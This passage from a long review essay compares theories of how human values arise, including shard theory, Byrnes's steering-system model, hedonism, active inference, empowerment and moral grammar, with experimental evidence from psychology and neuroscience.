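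The learning rule from the swimming example shows how this could work. Suppose that children start with their families' value for religious services, and that each child's genes determine how rewarding she finds a service. At each service her value moves a tenth of the way towards her reward, so after *n* services the family's value still has a weight of 0.9^*n*. If family values and innate rewards vary equally and independently, the heritability of the children's values (the share of the differences between them that genes account for) rises from 12% after three services to 78% after ten, even though every child has learned her value.

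High heritability is therefore compatible with learned values, although it counts against any theory in which everyone inherits the same rewards. But the reply does not identify which rewards differ. Byrnes gives the example of a woman whose innate rewards make her receptive to authoritarian politics once she encounters it, but admits he doesn't know what kind of reward could do that. If a researcher can assume a new innate reward for every heritable value, the theory explains very little.

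### Shard theory

Pope and Turner set out their own explanation of values, called shard theory, later in 2022. In an interview with Pope, AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety, described the theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning. It makes three assumptions about the brain:

- Most of the cortex starts out with random local connections, even if genes determine its large-scale layout.
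- The brain constantly predicts what it will experience next and learns from its errors, which gives the person a model of the world.
- The brain has innate reward circuits, and a reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, so that they become more likely in similar situations.

Pope and Turner illustrate the theory with a baby who learns to like juice:

1. The baby happens to pick up a pouch of juice and drink from it. An innate circuit detects sugar while she is hungry and produces a reward, which makes her more likely to reach for juice when she sees it in front of her.
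2. By predicting what she will see, she learns that objects still exist when they are out of sight.
3. One day there is juice behind her. She happens to turn round, sees it and drinks it. The reward strengthens both her reaching and her turning round when she believes that juice is behind her.
4. After many such episodes she can look for juice and make plans to get it. Her planning also develops because it leads to rewards.

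A shard is a set of learned influences like these, which become active in situations similar to those where they were rewarded. The baby will also develop shards for other things, such as the company of friendly adults. When she chooses between plans, each active shard makes some plans more likely and others less likely. Pope and Turner use "value" for anything a shard steers a person towards, including juice, while Byrnes would call many of these desires.

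According to the theory, a person whose values come from reward doesn't necessarily want reward itself. When the baby drinks, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led her to the juice, which were about the pouch and not her reward circuit. As an adult, she might learn that an electrode in her brain could activate the circuit directly. She has no shard that favours getting the electrode, and her juice shard counts against it because she can foresee that she would drink less juice.

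Miller objected that many people, such as drug addicts, do pursue artificial rewards. Shard theory can partly explain this. Someone who has never taken heroin has no shard for it and may avoid it because she values her health and job. If she tries it, the reward strengthens whatever led her to take it. In 1954, Olds and Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever that sent a current to certain parts of their brains, but they had to experience the current before they could learn to seek it. The theory doesn't explain why some people who try a drug become addicted and others don't, unless we add that their innate rewards differ.

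### Explaining biases with shards

The philosopher Peter Singer observed that most people would ruin expensive clothes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few would give the same amount of money to save a child far away. Pope and Turner suggest that people learn to help others mostly through face-to-face encounters. An innate reward for seeing smiles, for example, would reinforce actions that make the children around us happy. The resulting shard would be most active when a child is visible and less active when we only read about one.

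A common alternative explanation is that humans evolved in small groups and inherited a preference for helping those nearby. Both explanations fit Singer's example. To test them, researchers could study people who often helped distant strangers as children and saw the results. If shard theory is right, distance should affect these people's willingness to help less than it affects other people's.

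The theory offers a similar explanation for scope insensitivity, the tendency for people's concern to grow much more slowly than the size of a problem. In a 1993 study by Desvousges and colleagues, people said how much they would pay to keep birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. On average they offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Pope and Turner argue that people who learned to help one individual at a time have no reason to care a hundred times as much about a hundred times as many. The imprecise coding of numbers discussed in the previous section could also weaken the effect of larger numbers, but on its own it would still leave a clearer rise in the amounts offered.

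Projection bias is the tendency to choose for the future as if one's present state will last. In 1998 Read and van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Among workers due to receive it at a time of day when people are usually hungry, 78% of those who were hungry when they chose picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 56% of those who had recently eaten. Pope and Turner think people correctly predict how they will feel, but hunger makes the shards for rich food more active at the moment of choice.

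This claim is easier to test because it implies that hunger should affect people's choices but not their predictions. Gilbert, Gill and Wilson reported in 2002 that hunger did affect people's predictions of how much they would enjoy eating spaghetti the next day, at least when they were distracted by another task. So mistaken forecasts seem to be part of the cause.

The sunk cost fallacy is the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. Pope and Turner offer two explanations. The shards that led a person to start are probably still active while she continues, which gives them more influence than usual. She can also see the benefits of what she is doing, while she has to imagine the alternatives.

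Neither explanation accounts well for an experiment that Arkes and Blumer published in 1985. People buying season tickets to a theatre were randomly assigned to pay either the full price of $15 or a lower price. In the first half of the season, those who paid full price attended about 4.1 plays, compared with 3.3 for those who got a discount. Everyone had the same tickets and decided at home whether to go, so the difference must have come from the price they had paid. A defender of shard theory could say that childhood lessons about waste had created a shard that responds to money spent. Arkes and Ayton similarly argued in 1999 that adults apply a rule against waste too widely.

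Evidence from animals is also mixed. Pope and Turner mention an experiment with pigeons whose results seemed to contradict their explanation. In 2018 Sweis and colleagues found that the longer mice, rats and humans had waited for a reward, the less likely they were to give up, even when the remaining wait was the same. The time they spent deciding, before they committed themselves, did not have this effect. This fits the idea that a course of action gains influence once it is under way, and makes it unlikely that the mice were following a rule against waste.

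### Whether shard theory makes predictions

Pope and Turner write that their theory "retrodicts" these patterns, meaning that it explains results already known. But as with Srivastava and Schrater's model of choice, we can usually invent a past that would produce a given bias, and often one that would produce the opposite. For example, Pope and Turner explain framing effects by saying that different wordings activate different shards. To predict that survival figures would make surgery more attractive, they would need to know beforehand which shards each wording activates, and how strongly.

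Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, describes the theory as a research programme on how a learner's rewards relate to the values it acquires, and claims that it makes predictions about both AI systems and humans. The predictions about AI systems are easier to test because researchers can record all of a system's training. In 2023, Mini and colleagues, including Turner, studied a neural network that had learned to reach cheese in the upper right part of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the upper right corner, depending on the maze. They could partly redirect it by changing the activity that represented the cheese's position. Training with one reward had therefore produced more than one goal, each active in different situations. Shard theory would predict this result, although a maze-solving network is very different from a person.

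With people, researchers can at least check whether a bias varies with experience. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length appear unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Segall and colleagues reported in 1966 that American students saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari barely experienced the illusion. One explanation is that people learn it from seeing the corners of rooms and buildings. Amir and Firestone disputed this in 2025, partly because some animals also see the illusion. The origin of even this bias is still uncertain after sixty years, so it will be hard to establish that the sunk cost fallacy or scope insensitivity is learned.

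People can also acquire values without a long series of rewards. *Shard theory is it true for humans* compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. It finds that shard theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which an animal learns to associate a signal with a reward, but that the theory neglects "top-down influences", which could include explicit beliefs and instructions. For example, someone who has always enjoyed eating meat may read a book about factory farming and stop eating meat in every setting within a week. Pope and Turner could reply that the book activated an existing concern for animals, but they would then have to explain how a shard that developed around pets so quickly began to affect what she orders in restaurants.

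Pope and Turner also acknowledge that they did not know how an innate circuit could produce some penalties at the right moment. For example, a person who sends a drunken text message may feel painful embarrassment the next day. Genes cannot specify a circuit that detects embarrassing text messages, and the sugar circuit in the juice example does not explain the penalty either.

### A learning system and a steering system

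In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2024) divides the brain into two systems. A learning system, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, builds a person's understanding of the world. A steering system, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs innate programs and sends out rewards. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects dozens of innate drives, more than "a few rewards" suggests. He uses "desire" to mean a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good in itself. A person can lose a desire if rewards stop following it.

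Byrnes answers Turner's problem by proposing that genes do not need to specify where a concept will be in the brain, because they can specify innate reactions and a process that learns which thoughts to connect to them. Suppose an innate circuit makes a child tense whenever she sees something that moves like a spider. Another circuit, which Byrnes calls a predictor, receives signals from much of her cortex and learns to predict when the tension will occur. It learns to rely on neurons that represent spiders, because their activity predicts the tension well. Eventually the predictor can produce the tension itself, so the child becomes nervous when somebody tells her that there is a spider behind her.

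The predictor could learn the wrong association if the child was daydreaming about a holiday when the spider appeared. Byrnes proposes that the steering system prevents this by involuntarily drawing her attention to the spider, so that she stops thinking about the holiday before the predictor learns anything.

Other people's feelings are harder to detect than spiders. For example, a woman might become tense whenever she talks to her boss, Zoe. One predictor in her brain learns that the sight of Zoe usually comes before tension. Another learns that when she is conscious of feeling tense, her body is tense. Byrnes suggests that on noticing another person, the brain ignores its own bodily signals for a fraction of a second, so any thoughts of tension at that moment come from how Zoe looks and sounds. The second predictor still treats those thoughts as the woman's own tension, so its output gives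 the steering system information about how Zoe seems to feel.

An innate circuit can then turn Zoe's feelings into a reward. In a simplified form,

reward = importance × friendliness × the other person's apparent pleasure

Friendliness is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and importance reflects how much seems to depend on the other person. Suppose someone is in pain, with an apparent pleasure of −2 and an importance of 0.5. If he is a friend, with a friendliness of 1, the reward is −1, so his pain is unpleasant to watch. If he is an enemy, with a friendliness of −1, the reward is +1, so his pain is enjoyable to watch.

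Byrnes divides the rewards from this circuit into four kinds:

| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy: you want him to be happy | Approval: you want him to think well of you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude: you want him to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight with him |

### Sympathy and approval

The sympathy reward makes people want to relieve a friend's suffering, but it also gives them a reason to avoid noticing it. A man who visits a sick friend can reduce his own discomfort by helping her or by thinking about something else. Byrnes lists other ways, such as seeing the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant, as less than a person, or as better off than she is. He thinks people are often motivated to adopt these beliefs, which would help explain why slave owners could be indifferent to their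 slaves' suffering. The same circuit can also respond when it shouldn't, as when someone feels sorry for a teddy bear.

Shard theory attributes people's neglect of distant strangers to a lack of past rewards for helping them. Byrnes's model implies instead that people seldom think about these strangers vividly enough to trigger the circuit, and that they have a reason not to try. If Pope and Turner are right, more practice in helping distant people should reduce this neglect. If Byrnes is right, vivid pictures of suffering should increase donations but may also lead people to look away.

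Byrnes needs something else to explain why people stay with a suffering friend when they could leave. Part of his answer is the approval reward, the pleasure of being admired for kindness. He thinks the desire for approval comes from the same circuit as sympathy. The circuit responds strongly to eye contact, and someone who makes eye contact with you is usually thinking about you. You therefore often receive the reward when someone seems pleased with you in particular, and you learn to want their good opinion.

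If one circuit produces both motives, we might expect compassionate people to be especially eager for approval, but Byrnes doesn't think they are. He explains this by proposing that people differ in what triggers the circuit. Someone who reacts to eye contact but barely notices a stranger across the room will learn to want approval more than she learns compassion, while someone with the opposite pattern will learn more compassion than desire for approval. This is possible, but it lets the model fit almost any correlation between the two traits unless researchers measure the reactions separately.

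In a second essay from 2025, Byrnes uses the approval reward to explain why people follow norms. For example, thirteen-year-olds copy the clothes and opinions of seventeen-year-olds, whom they admire, and ignore those of forty-year-olds. People can also get a weaker reward by imagining approval, perhaps thousands of times a day, and Byrnes believes this is the source of pride. The norms themselves come from the surrounding culture, so the same innate reward could lead people to value honesty in one group and ruthlessness in another.

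It is less clear that a desire for approval can explain why people punish others for breaking norms. Punishing a liar wins approval only if people already see punishment as a sign of honesty, so somebody must have punished liars for another reason first. Byrnes replied with an example in which two sisters disagree about dinner, and one becomes angry because the other is making her evening worse. In his account, people learn from many such quarrels that anger at an action shows strong disapproval of it. They can then show a friend that they share her values by becoming angry at those who violate them.

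A rival explanation is that people have psychological machinery dedicated to norms. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes it as mechanisms for learning the rules of one's society, following them and punishing those who don't. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello found in 2008 that three-year-olds protested when a puppet broke the rules of a game the children had just learned. If people have this machinery, we would expect them to start enforcing rules early, even when breaking the rules harms no one. But by age three, children may have already learned from their parents that people object when others break rules, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the machinery exists.

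### What neuroscience supports

Byrnes is much less confident about the later steps of his model than the earlier ones. He has no real doubts about the two systems, the innate detectors, or the predictors, and he feels fairly good about his proposals for attention and empathy. He calls the specific social drives speculative and "oversimplified at best". The work is still a preprint, and he published its third version in May 2026.

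The idea that people learn from rewards has strong support. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, a sympathetic assessment of Byrnes's work, notes that the activity of some dopamine-releasing neurons closely matches the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected, which is (*r* − *V*) in the swimming example. There is also good evidence for innate detectors. The superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem, picks out movement, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing a scene.

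Several findings suggest that the steering system is complicated. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found that a disproportionate number of cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if genes specify those regions in detail. But these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, so the variety of cells doesn't show how many rewards there are. More direct evidence comes from studies of particular circuits, which have identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead the animal to seek company, and others that help control mating.

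Some evidence suggests that brains have predictors that connect learned concepts to innate reactions. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a region that learns associations, so a small brain can train many predictors at once. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird remembers from its tutor, so the bird's brain must calculate this reward from something it has learned. But Asterisk describes the details of Byrnes's theory as far from validated.

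Researchers have not found the circuit that is supposed to produce compassion and spite. Byrnes guesses that the hypothalamus contains the neurons for friend and enemy and those that signal the presence of another person. Bartal and colleagues reported behavior consistent with the theory in 2014. Rats freed trapped strangers of a familiar strain but not of an unfamiliar one, and living with a rat of another strain was enough for them to help strangers of that strain. Byrnes points out that rats may help for simpler reasons, such as finding the sounds of a contented rat rewarding. He found no clear evidence on whether rats go out of their way to make an enemy suffer.

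The theory is even harder to test in humans. The hypothalamus is too small for the usual brain scanners to show clearly, according to an interview published by the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London. Most of what neuroscientists know about its role in social behaviour therefore comes from other animals, which may not desire approval at all.

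## Theories that derive most values from a single drive

Byrnes expects people to have dozens of innate drives. Other theorists hope to need only one, and treat nearly everything else people care about as a means to it. Their candidates include pleasure, accurate prediction and influence over the future. A theory like this has to explain why people want such different things without adding a new drive for each. It also has to rule out some behaviour, since otherwise it can't be used to predict what people will do.

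### Pleasure

Psychological hedonism is the claim that only pleasure and pain motivate people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jeremy Bentham's statement that nature has put mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain, and pleasure". The claim is about what motivates people, so it could be true even if things other than pleasure are worth having.

Hedonism can easily explain variety in what people value, because different activities please different people and they can learn from experience which ones do. It can also explain apparent sacrifices. According to a hedonist, a father gets up at night for his baby because her crying distresses him or because he enjoys comforting her.

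The English clergyman Joseph Butler attacked this view in a 1726 sermon (reproduced by the online archive Project Canterbury). He argued that eating would give us no more pleasure than swallowing a stone if we did not already have an appetite for food. Similarly, a football supporter enjoys her team's victory only because she wanted it to win. Butler reasoned that if a pleasure depends on an earlier desire for something else, that earlier desire cannot be a desire for pleasure.

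The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that Butler's conclusion does not follow. Suppose a man with no interest in football sees how much his friends enjoy it, and starts following a team so that he can enjoy it too. He comes to want the team to win, and its victories then please him. His desire for victory came before that pleasure, but an earlier desire for pleasure produced it. Robert Stewart also argues that Butler's main objection fails in *Butler's Argument Against Psychological Hedonism* (2020). Some pleasures also need no earlier desire, since newborn babies seem to enjoy sugar the first time they taste it.

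Butler's example of the stone is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use hedonism as a generator of values. To predict what a person will do, a hedonist has to know that food pleases people and stones don't, and whether company, music and revenge do. Hedonism doesn't supply this information, so it needs either a list of innate pleasures or a second theory that produces one.

Experiments on animals also suggest that wanting something and liking it are separate processes. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, which gives researchers a rough measure of liking. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found that rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine stopped eating, but still licked their lips at sugar as much as before. In 2013 Berridge and another colleague, Mike Robinson, reported an experiment in which rats learned that the appearance of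 a lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and moved away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats' bodies short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed towards it before they had tasted the salt in their new state, which showed that they wanted it even though they had only ever found it unpleasant.

The behavior of the salt-deprived rats counts against the version of hedonism in which animals pursue whatever pleased them in the past. A hedonist could reply that the rats' brains predicted how good the salt would now taste, and rats that are short of salt do like it. That reply works less well for drug addicts, who often crave a drug more as they come to enjoy it less.

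Researchers can test particular hedonist explanations of kindness. In 1981 Daniel Batson and colleagues had 44 students watch a woman who appeared to be receiving electric shocks, and let them offer to take her place. If people help only to end their own distress, those who are free to stop watching should do that instead. Among students who could soon stop watching, 10 of the 11 who believed the woman was similar to them offered to swap, compared with 2 of the 11 who believed she was different. So escaping the sight was probably not the main motive of those who thought she was like them. A hedonist can still say they helped to avoid guilt or, if another experiment rules that out, to feel proud.

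According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most versions of the theory include unconscious desires for pleasure, which makes them even harder to refute. The encyclopedia describes weak versions, which claim only that pleasure and pain have some influence on behaviour, as uncontroversially true but not especially useful.

### Prediction error and valence

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, gives the brain the single task of keeping its observations close to its predictions. It can do this by changing the predictions or by acting on the world. Someone who predicts that she is holding a cup can make the prediction true by reaching for it. The quantity to minimise is the surprise of an observation,

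surprise = −log₂ P(observation)

where P is the probability that the brain's model gives to the observation. Something with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and something with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of about 10 bits. The brain cannot calculate surprise exactly, so in the theory it minimises an approximation known as free energy.

According to the "dark room" objection, an agent that wanted only to avoid surprise would find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing unpredictable would happen. People don't behave like this. In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid students well to lie in bed wearing gloves and goggles that blurred everything, and found it hard to keep them for more than two or three days.

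Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that an animal's model includes expectations, fixed by evolution, about its own body. Suppose a person's model always assigns a probability of 0.99 to being well fed and 0.01 to being starved. The surprise is then about 0.01 bits for being well fed and 6.6 bits for being starved. After a few days in the dark room she would be starving, which would be extremely surprising under her model even though the lack of food made it predictable. She can reduce her surprise only by going out to eat.

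This gets people out of the room, but the expectation of being fed now does the same work as a drive to eat. The same method can represent any preferences at all. If *u* is a person's utility function, we can give her a model in which the probability of each outcome is proportional to 2 to the power of *u*. Then

surprise = constant − *u*(outcome)

and whatever minimises her surprise also maximises her utility. A person who loved gravel and hated food would fit the theory equally well, with different expectations. To explain why humans are not like that, the theory needs a list of the expectations they are born with, which is about as long as a list of innate drives.

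Curiosity is another possible reason to leave the dark room. In active inference, an agent chooses between plans partly by how much it expects to learn from them. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) shows that such agents try to keep a wide range of future states within their control, which leads them to seek information. But they also have to keep their observations likely under their model, so what the model contains still matters. Curiosity might explain why a well-fed person leaves the room, but not why she goes to see her sister rather than a stranger.

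Gordon Worley thinks that valence, the pleasantness of experience, describes much of how people decide, and that preferences are only patterns in their decisions. In this account, a person's preference for tea summarises her tendency to choose it but doesn't cause her to do so. This would explain why stated preferences predict behaviour badly, and why animals can decide without knowing what they prefer. Worley acknowledges that valence alone does not fully explain wishes about one's own wishes, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes.

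Worley also needs to explain what makes an experience pleasant. In 2019 he suggested that small prediction errors feel good and large ones feel bad. But a lottery win is a huge prediction error and feels wonderful, while a patient who expects bad news doesn't feel good when she gets it. Worley could say that at some deeper level people always expect to be healthy and fairly rich, but then he would be relying on expectations fixed by biology, as Friston does. Without prediction error, his account has the same problem as hedonism. It identifies something that many decisions have in common but doesn't predict which experiences will have it.

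### Measuring influence over the future

Empowerment is easier to test because it has a definition that makes no mention of what the agent wants. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, defined it as the capacity of a communication channel that runs from an agent's actions to what its senses later register. Many later researchers use the later state of the world instead. If *A* is the agent's action and *S*′ is the later state, the empowerment of the present state *s* is

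*E*(*s*) = max [*H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*)]

Here *H*(*S*′) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the later state for an observer who doesn't know the agent's action, and *H*(*S*′ | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows it. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could divide its choices between the available actions. Empowerment is high when the agent can bring about many different results and the result of each action is predictable. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same result has an empowerment of zero.

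*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates empowerment with lights. An on-off switch reliably produces two results, which gives 1 bit of empowerment. A dial that reliably produces eight levels of brightness gives log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If each turn of the dial produced a random level, the dial would give 0 bits and be worse than the switch.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) proves that in a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states. The second term is zero because the action determines the resulting state. The first term is largest when every reachable state is equally likely, which the agent can achieve by picking one route to each state and choosing among those routes with equal probability.

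Suppose an agent on a grid can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay put. In one step from the centre it can reach 5 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. From a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it where it was. It can reach only 3 squares, which gives 1.58 bits. On a large grid, the difference remains over more steps:

| Steps | Squares reachable from the centre | Empowerment | Squares reachable from a corner | Empowerment |
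|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| 5 | 61 | 5.93 bits | 21 | 4.39 bits |

An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore leave the corner, even though it was not programmed to avoid corners. Klyubin and his colleagues also put a box on the grid. Being near an immovable box reduces the agent's empowerment, because the box blocks some routes. But if the agent can push the box, being near it raises five-step empowerment from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79, because the agent now controls the box's position as well as its own. This increase occurs only if the agent can see the box.

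Mazes have a similar effect. *Empowerment* (2013), a review by Salge, Glackin and Polani, describes a maze of 100 squares in which the agent has 3,125 possible sequences of five actions. These lead to between 11 and 46 squares, depending on where the agent starts. Squares with high empowerment tend to have short routes to the rest of the maze. Klyubin and his colleagues suggest that a predator would change the squares' empowerment, because every action has the same effect for an agent that has been eaten, so its empowerment is zero.

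### Deriving values from empowerment

*Empowerment*, a second 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, connects the measure with things that animals and people pursue. More sugar gives a bacterium more time to move to different places, higher status gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and more money gives a person more opportunities. Achieving any of these seemingly separate goals increases the number of things the individual could do next.

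Jacob Cannell, whose account of imprinting relied on innate circuits for sexual attraction and empathy, argued in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) that empowerment, or influence over one's future, explains most other human values. He reasons that natural selection rewards reproduction, but no brain could plan in detail for something that typically happens decades after birth, or about a hundred billion cycles of brain activity by his estimate. Nearly any distant goal is easier to reach with more knowledge, resources and allies, so a brain that sought empowerment would tend to do what reproduction requires without having to calculate it.

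Cannell then derives particular values from empowerment. A newborn cannot steer the world until she learns what her actions do, so she has a reason to be curious and explore. Much of what a person can achieve depends on other people's cooperation, so she has a reason to want status. She also has a reason to want wealth, which gives her more options directly, and to stay alive, because dying would reduce her empowerment to zero. Cannell thinks that fun has the same source, and that video games are popular because they let players gain new powers far faster than real life does.

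The word "almost" in Cannell's title covers sex and the love people feel for family and allies. An animal that cared only about its own options would have no reason to mate or to give its food to its young. These exceptions are large, since many people would say they care most about their children. Cannell partly accounts for love of family by treating close allies as a group whose members work to empower the whole group, but people also care for dying parents, who can do little to increase their options.

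A drive for empowerment also does not easily explain why people do things they enjoy for their own sake. A person who spends money gives up the options it provided, so someone who wanted only empowerment would never spend her savings on a holiday unless the trip led to more options later. She would hesitate to make any promise she could not take back. Byrnes objected in the comments on the essay that humans want to have fun and not suffer as ends in themselves. Cannell, who hopes developers could make AI systems safe by having them empower people, replied that short-term and long-term benefits always compete, and that empowerment is meant to cover the long term.

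The choice of time horizon also makes the theory less testable than the formula suggests. A student who stays in to revise has fewer options this evening and perhaps more in ten years. A theorist who can pick the horizon after seeing what the student does can describe either staying in or going out as maximising her empowerment.

### Where empowering behaviour comes from

Byrnes accepts that people do many things that increase their empowerment, but he objects that this does not show they have a drive for it. He distinguishes three possible origins for such behaviour: people have a specific innate drive for it, they learned through experience that it leads to good things, or they worked this out by reasoning or from other people. For example, most people avoid prison without ever having been there, so they did not learn to avoid it by trial and error.

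Several kinds of observation can help distinguish these explanations. Baby mice run from a bird-like shape the first time they see one, before they could have learned or reasoned about birds. Young animals play at fighting, although the benefit comes months or years later, too late for them to learn the behaviour by trial and error. Byrnes also sees evidence for an innate drive when people continue a behaviour in situations where it doesn't help them, such as getting furious with a fictional character or a piece of furniture. Involuntary reactions such as laughter suggest that fun is partly innate, and rats still play together after researchers have removed their cortex.

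Cannell explains play differently. His young dog liked to chase his cat and pin it to the floor. At first the cat attacked about as often as the dog did, but after learning that it nearly always lost the wrestling, it switched to running away or ambushing the dog from somewhere safe. Cannell thinks the cat was avoiding a state in which it could do very little, and that one drive for empowerment is simpler than a separate drive against each way of being helpless. He concedes that this does not explain why neither animal used its full strength. It also does not explain why the cat wanted to play with the dog at all, a desire Byrnes considers innate.

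Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about whether an animal could calculate what will empower it. Byrnes points out that carrying lock picks increases a person's options in a city but is useless weight on a mountain, so she has to know where she is going to judge whether they will help, and a newborn knows much less than she does. Flapping is of no immediate use to a baby bat or a baby human, yet baby bats flap constantly and human babies do not. Byrnes concludes that each species has innate drives to practise its own movements. Cannell replies that bats and humans have very different arms, and that simulated agents rewarded only for having more options have learned to walk and balance. The simulations show that a general drive can produce such skills with enough practice, but not that babies acquire them this way.

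Status is the hardest case to settle. Byrnes believes that people differ in how much they care about it, partly for genetic reasons, which would be odd if everyone had just discovered that status is useful. Cannell answers that children learn to influence their parents' beliefs the same way they learn to control their limbs, and that genes could affect how much weight a child's brain gives to curiosity compared with keeping options open. As with other learned values, heritability alone cannot show which account is right.

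Byrnes and Cannell disagree less than it first appears. When Byrnes estimated that a full description of the innate human reward function would take thousands of lines of code, Cannell said this sounded reasonable. Cannell also says that evolution gave animals various approximations of a drive for empowerment. Byrnes agrees that a fear of heights is part of such an approximation, because falling off a cliff leaves a person with few options. But he sees no advantage in describing it that way, since one could equally say that people who fall off cliffs have fewer children. If empowerment only explains why evolution favoured a collection of drives, we still have to find out what those drives are.

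### Evidence that people seek control

Studies of infants give the best evidence that people want control for its own sake. In the 1970s Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile above the cot, so that kicking made the mobile move. Babies as young as three months learned to kick to move it. Yiu and her colleagues report that babies in similar studies kept moving the mobile even when they had stopped looking at it, apart from a quick glance to check that it had worked. They smiled and cooed when their own actions moved it, but not when it moved regardless of what they did. Babies that young have had little chance to learn what control is good for, so by Byrnes's own tests they probably have an innate drive for it, though this doesn't mean that their other drives come from it.

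The evidence from adults is less direct. In a 2004 game by Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely, players earned money by clicking in rooms behind three doors, and any door they neglected gradually disappeared. Players gave up earnings to keep doors open, even when they had little interest in the rooms. They did much the same when they could easily bring back a door that had vanished. Shin and Ariely concluded that the players disliked losing things more than they valued flexibility.

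In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) let 26 children and 24 adults play a game similar to Minecraft for up to 20 minutes, with no score or stated goal. Players who discovered more of what the game allowed also had higher empowerment. But the researchers added up empowerment over all the situations in the game and assumed that untried actions gave a player little control, so someone who explored widely would tend to get a high total whatever their motive. Players who discovered more also tended to visit a greater variety of situations, among both children and adults.

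Yiu and her colleagues separated control from variety in an experiment with 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. Participants watched three machines that made stars. One always made the same size, one made a size that depended on the slot used, and one made sizes at random. When asked which machine they would keep for making new things, 75% of the adults and 49% of the children picked the one with slots, which offered both control and variety. When choosing a machine to play with, 59% of the adults still picked it, but only 31% of the children did, and the children's choices were split about evenly among the three. If empowerment were the main source of fun, children should have preferred the machine with slots for play too. Some of them may have enjoyed not knowing which star would come out.

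## Whether moral judgements follow from a few principles

Moral judgements are only part of human values, so a theory of them has to explain why people condemn broken promises, but not why they enjoy swimming or video games. Psychologists have suggested that moral judgements come from a kind of grammar, from solutions to a few problems of cooperation, or from guesses about what everyone would agree to. Some philosophers doubt that any such proposal can succeed, because they think whether something counts for or against an action always depends on the context.

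### A moral grammar

Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little language to work out its grammar from scratch, and so must be born knowing part of it. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) ask whether children also start with a universal moral grammar, since their experience may be too limited to explain the moral judgements they make. The legal scholar John Mikhail has developed this idea in the most detail. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), he uses concepts from Chomsky's linguistics to describe what people know about morality and where that knowledge comes from.

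Much of the evidence comes from trolley problems, in which a runaway train will kill five people unless someone does something that kills one. In 2007 Hauser, Mikhail and three colleagues published the results of an online experiment in which several thousand people judged actions like these:

| Action | Judged it permissible |
|---|---|
| Denise turns the train onto a side track, where it kills a man | 85% |
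| Frank pushes a heavy man off a footbridge, and his body stops the train | 12% |
| Ned turns the train onto a loop that leads back to the five, and a heavy man on the loop stops it | 56% |
| Oscar turns the train onto a similar loop, where a heavy object stops it but a man in front of the object dies | 72% |

Mikhail's explanation is that people unconsciously analyse each story in steps:

1. They put the events in order and work out what causes what.
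2. They label the effects as good or bad.
3. They assume that the person is trying to bring about the good effect. Anything that her plan needs in order to work is a means, and any other result is a side effect.
4. They forbid killing and harmful contact, unless the harm is only a side effect, the good outweighs it and there is no less harmful way to achieve the same good.

Philosophers call the exception in the last step the principle of double effect. Denise's action qualifies because her plan would work just as well if the side track were empty, but Frank's doesn't because he needs the man's body to stop the train.

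Ned and Oscar provide a better test of the principle, because they do nearly the same thing and differ mainly in whether the man's death is a means. Their approval rates are 16 percentage points apart, compared with 73 for Denise and Frank. Something else must explain most of the larger gap, possibly physical force. In 2009 Joshua Greene and colleagues found that 31% of people approved of pushing the man off the footbridge, but 63% approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor, even though his body stops the train in both cases. Mikhail could add a rule about force, but each new rule makes the grammar more like a list.

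The pattern seems to hold across cultures. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported how 70,000 people in 42 countries had answered three of these dilemmas. Overall, 81% accepted turning the train onto a side track, 72% using the man on the loop and 51% pushing the man off the bridge. The order was the same in every country, although the percentages varied widely.

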